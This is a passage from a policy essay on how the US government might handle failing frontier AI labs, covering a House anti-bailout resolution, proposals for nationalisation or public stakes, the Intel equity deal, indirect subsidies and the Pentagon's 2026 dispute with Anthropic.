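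The resolution's preamble makes that promise harder to believe. It warns that an AI crash could do as much damage as the 2008 financial crisis or more, and that AI firms owe trillions of dollars, much of it in private credit markets that outsiders cannot see. The Open Markets Institute adds that American shares are worth more than twice the country's annual output and that about 60 per cent of Americans own shares. Officials who believed this would find it very hard not to intervene in a crash.

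The sponsors can reply that a fall in share prices makes households poorer but does not start a bank run, and that the government can help households directly. According to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026), they want unemployment insurance, food support and other spending to rise automatically in a downturn. Like having a buyer ready, this support would make a refusal to rescue a lab more believable, because the lab's failure would do less harm to the country. It would not help an official who is worried about losing the best model for defending computer networks.

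The resolution may also rule out some cheap and useful help. It opposes federal assistance that keeps an insolvent AI firm operating, which could include a short loan to pay the people guarding the model weights while a court looks for a buyer. The Energy Department provided similar help when it paid to keep USEC's test centrifuges running during the company's bankruptcy. The resolution would seem to allow a contract with a solvent new owner, like the Pentagon's with Iridium.

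The resolution only states the House's opinion, and it lapses when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The sponsors would then have to introduce it again, in a House with a Democratic majority.

### Turn the lab into a public laboratory

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders accept that the two companies may fail but want the country to keep what they make. They argue that frontier models are expensive to build, short-lived and too alike to command high prices, while open models only a few months behind are free. The companies may therefore never earn a return for shareholders, even as more people find their products useful.

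Schneier and Sanders would split each company in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The computing side would run like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and regulated prices. Investors and executives would get no payoff, and researchers would earn civil-service pay. Schneier and Sanders note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs.

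Schneier and Sanders's reasons for expecting the companies to fail also weaken the case for saving them. If free models are nearly as good, the public has a substitute. Schneier and Sanders would answer that a public lab could do things companies won't, such as training only on properly licensed data, refusing advertising and explaining openly how its models work. That is a reasonable argument for a public lab. Congress could found one without taking over a failed company, though a takeover would add an experienced team and millions of existing users.

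The pay rule would probably drive away much of that team. Schneier and Sanders say that anyone unhappy with civil-service pay can leave, but Meta has paid individual researchers tens of millions of dollars. Most American national laboratories avoid the problem because universities or companies run them under contract and set the pay. The same arrangement would put a contractor between Congress and the researchers. Calling the lab a national laboratory would also guarantee little openness, since national laboratories such as Los Alamos do a great deal of secret weapons work.

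Cost is another difficulty. At their July to September 2026 rates, Anthropic and OpenAI together spend about $154 billion a year and collect about $108 billion from customers. Taxpayers would have to cover the remaining $46 billion, not counting OpenAI's pay in shares. That is nearly a quarter of the $200 billion research budget that Schneier and Sanders say Congress already manages. The two would save money by ending the companies' rival training runs, and they don't want the lab to pursue AI that could replace people. The lab would then fall behind any competitor that kept spending. Schneier and Sanders can accept that, but it would defeat the purpose of a rescue meant to stay ahead of China.

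Their condition, rejection by the markets, has not been met. They wrote in August, when Nvidia's shares were falling, and Anthropic made a record share sale in November.

### Own part of it beforehand

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, proposed that the public take half of each leading AI company and put the shares in a wealth fund. Sam Altman asked to see him. Altman said that he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50 per cent (Cappelletti and Kim 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*). On 5 June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and described this as making the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). By July Altman was reportedly suggesting that each leading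 company give the government a 5 per cent stake (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, gives OpenAI's valuation as $850 billion. At that valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.5 billion and a 50 per cent stake $425 billion. Stan adds that no legal mechanism exists for either.

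Supporters of a stake argue that the public bears many of the costs of AI and should share the profits. Taking shares while the companies can still raise money would not be a rescue, but it might make a later one more likely. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that a large owner has a reason to make sure the companies never fail. A larger stake strengthens that reason. If OpenAI collapsed and a rescue restored half its value, the rescue would be worth about $21 billion to a government with a 5 per cent stake and $212 billion to one with half.

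There is little evidence on how the current administration would behave. Cappelletti and Kim recall that it considered taking over the failing Spirit Airlines in 2026, could not agree terms and let the airline close. But the administration owned no part of Spirit, so it had no investment to protect.

The free-market think tank R Street opposes a government stake of any size, because it thinks governments use even small holdings to interfere. Its best example is the carmaker Renault. In 2015 a new French law was about to give double votes to long-term shareholders, including the state, and Renault's board backed a plan to keep one vote for each share. The state spent about $1.3 billion to raise its holding temporarily from 15 to almost 20 per cent, then blocked the plan and so gained more votes.

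R Street's other cases are weaker. It blames slow German broadband on the state's shares in Deutsche Telekom, but Britain sold its last shares in BT in 1993 and was also slow to replace copper lines. It blames political bargaining for the costly delays to the Airbus A380, yet concedes that state backing created a serious competitor to Boeing. It also treats any partial stake as a "golden share", a term that usually means a special share with a veto, like the one Britain kept in Rolls-Royce. The US government has such rights in U.S. Steel and, R Street reports, used them to stop the company closing a plant in Illinois.

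Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of public stakes overlook their civic benefits. Supporters could also avoid the Renault problem by having the government give up its voting rights, but it would then have no say over how a lab behaves, roughly as in the Intel deal.

### The Intel stake as a model

In August 2025 the US government received 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, about 17 per cent below the market price. The $8.9 billion total came from money Intel was already owed, $5.7 billion in grants for chip factories and $3.2 billion for a programme to make chips for the military. CFi.CN's *政府零成本获英特尔近10%股权 董事会压力下妥协* (2026), a Chinese account of the papers from a shareholder lawsuit, says officials made the stake a condition of releasing the $5.7 billion. The government also got the right to buy another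 5 per cent at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factory business.

The government promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It took no board seat and no special rights to information. It also gave up its rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion in grants or to share in the profits they produced. The state therefore gave up conditions it could have enforced as a funder in return for shares that carry almost no say in the company. Anyone who wants a stake in an AI lab for oversight should consider that trade-off before copying the deal.

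The stake has done well as an investment, but not steadily. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, puts its value at about $61 billion on 22 June 2026, when Intel's shares closed at a record, and $24 billion on 6 November. Even the lower figure is 2.7 times the purchase price. But a gain on one company over 15 months is weak evidence for the policy, and little evidence on whether the factories are better run. Lincicome (2026), in *The Government's Intel Bet Was Even Worse Than Expected*, complains that the one stake has grown into a large and risky portfolio.

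The shareholder Richard Paisner is suing Intel's board and the Commerce Department over the deal, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

The government was withholding grants it owed Intel. It owes the AI labs no comparable grants, so a healthy lab could refuse a deal like Intel's, but a lab that needed a loan to pay next month's computing bill could not.

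### Support without the name of rescue

The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* claims that the US government has already begun to bail out the industry. AI Now, a research group critical of the large AI companies, lists direct investment in AI firms, tax credits for data centres, faster government adoption of AI, help with sales abroad, and a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centres. The administration presents its measures as a way to win a race with other countries. It assumes that the United States needs more computing and electricity than companies will build as quickly as the administration wants.

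AI Now defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse. A loan for Microsoft's electricity supply does not meet that definition, because Microsoft is among the most profitable companies in the world. Most items on the list are ordinary subsidies, which may be wasteful but are not rescues. Some could still help a weak lab survive. For example, if government offices all bought from one struggling company, the purchases could amount to a main-customer contract.

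The argument sharpened in November 2026 over the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill to speed up permits for power plants, transmission lines and other energy projects. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) called the bill a covert bailout. The term comes from the law professor Cheryl Block, who distinguished overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, from covert ones, such as looser rules, tax relief and protection from competition. Dylan Gyauch-Lewis works for the Revolving Door Project, and Matthew Scherer wrote the Open Markets Institute's report on bailouts, so their article extends the case for bankruptcy to cover aid given before a failure.

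Environmentalists instead complained that Congress's permitting bill would encourage gas-powered data centres (Chow, 2026, *Congress's Permitting Bill Is a 'Massive Giveaway'*). Its defenders could point out that it makes data centres pay for their energy costs (ABC News, 2026, *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*). Heatmap News' *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026) judged it "neither all good nor all bad". Congress had passed the bill by 1 December, and the final version helps renewable energy as well as fossil fuels, according to Blum (2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*).

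The bill's timing and scope count against calling it a rescue. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say favours to the industry accelerated in November as investors began to sell AI shares, but two Republican and two Democratic senators were already promoting the bill on 30 September. It also helps any energy project that qualifies.

Another measure in their article deserves more attention. On 12 November the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, presenting this as an update to ageing rules. Smaller penalties might encourage companies to report incidents sooner, but they also weaken the incentive to prevent them, much as an expected rescue does. In the earlier example, a precaution costing $0.3 billion a year saved a lab with $20 billion of assets only $0.1 billion. If the law capped the lab's liability at $5 billion, the saving would fall to $0.025 billion.

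The other measure concerns data-centre debt. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer say the US Securities and Exchange Commission signalled over the summer that it would exempt some of this debt from important rules. Lenders could then package risky loans and sell them more widely. If pension funds and insurers end up holding that debt, a crash will hurt many more people, and a later government will be under more pressure to step in. This would also weaken the claim that AI firms are not like banks.

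### Control without ownership

A government can also direct a private company without buying any of it, using contracts, licences and emergency powers to decide what the company sells, to whom or on what terms. Private owners keep the shares and bear the losses. People call this soft nationalisation, and the term is used that way here, though R Street uses "soft" for partial shareholdings. The Commerce Department's export order of June 2026 had this effect on Anthropic when the company switched off its two most advanced models. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure the government can apply before any rescue.

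American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could neither see how the Pentagon used the model nor block any use. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

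On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage government systems, and cut it off from federal agencies and defence contractors. Alternatively, he might treat it as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

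Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. In March the Pentagon ordered its own offices to remove Claude within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

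The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic went to two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair process. She called the official record slim. It consisted mainly of a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. Lin said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

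On 25 September the D.C. Circuit federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a 2018 procurement law. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. It held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and those its contractors run for it, but Lin's ruling set aside the much wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

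In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues that the armed forces cannot rely on a vital supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch, but it does little to justify stopping an unrelated contractor from using Claude in its payroll department.

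On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and the ruling stands until the court acts. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

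Anthropic could afford to refuse. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 per cent of the company's current revenue. The wider ban was more dangerous, and Anthropic told the appeals court that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. But the company had other customers and willing investors. If a main-customer contract had rescued it, the Pentagon might have provided most of its income, and refusing could have meant closing. A government could therefore put more pressure on a rescued lab than Anthropic faced in this dispute.

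### What the proposals leave blank

| Proposal | Audit | Secrecy | Safety regulation | Foreign rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy, as the House sponsors summarise it | More transparency, no named auditor | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing on foreign buyers |
| Public laboratories | Oversight by Congress, no named auditor | Open models, nothing on military use | Safety as part of the mission, no outside regulator | Less racing, no plan if others keep racing |
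| Minority stake on Intel's terms | No special access to information | Nothing | Nothing | Right to more shares if Intel gives up control of its factories |
| Support without the name | Depends on each measure | Depends on each contract | Lower liability for cybersecurity incidents | Help for exports of American AI |

The AI Now Institute says the most about oversight of indirect support. Its *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* proposes that Congress use its control of spending to supervise federal money for data centres. Its *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* proposes repealing existing subsidies and attaching enforceable conditions to new money.

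With a gift of 5 per cent, GAO could presumably audit the fund that held the shares, but not the lab itself. A public laboratory would be much easier to audit. However, the agency running it would also judge its safety unless Congress created a separate regulator, which Schneier and Sanders do not propose.

The largest gap in the proposals is secrecy, given what the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic. None of them covers whether a lab that took public money could still refuse a military use, or whether the public would learn that it had agreed to one. Schneier and Sanders want openness, but the government that would own the laboratories they propose would also be asking for secret work.

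The simplest gap to fill is in the bankruptcy proposal. Its House sponsors want sales that avoid concentrating the industry further, which would count against a large American rival as the buyer. A foreign company might then make the best remaining offer, and the sponsors' summary doesn't cover that case.
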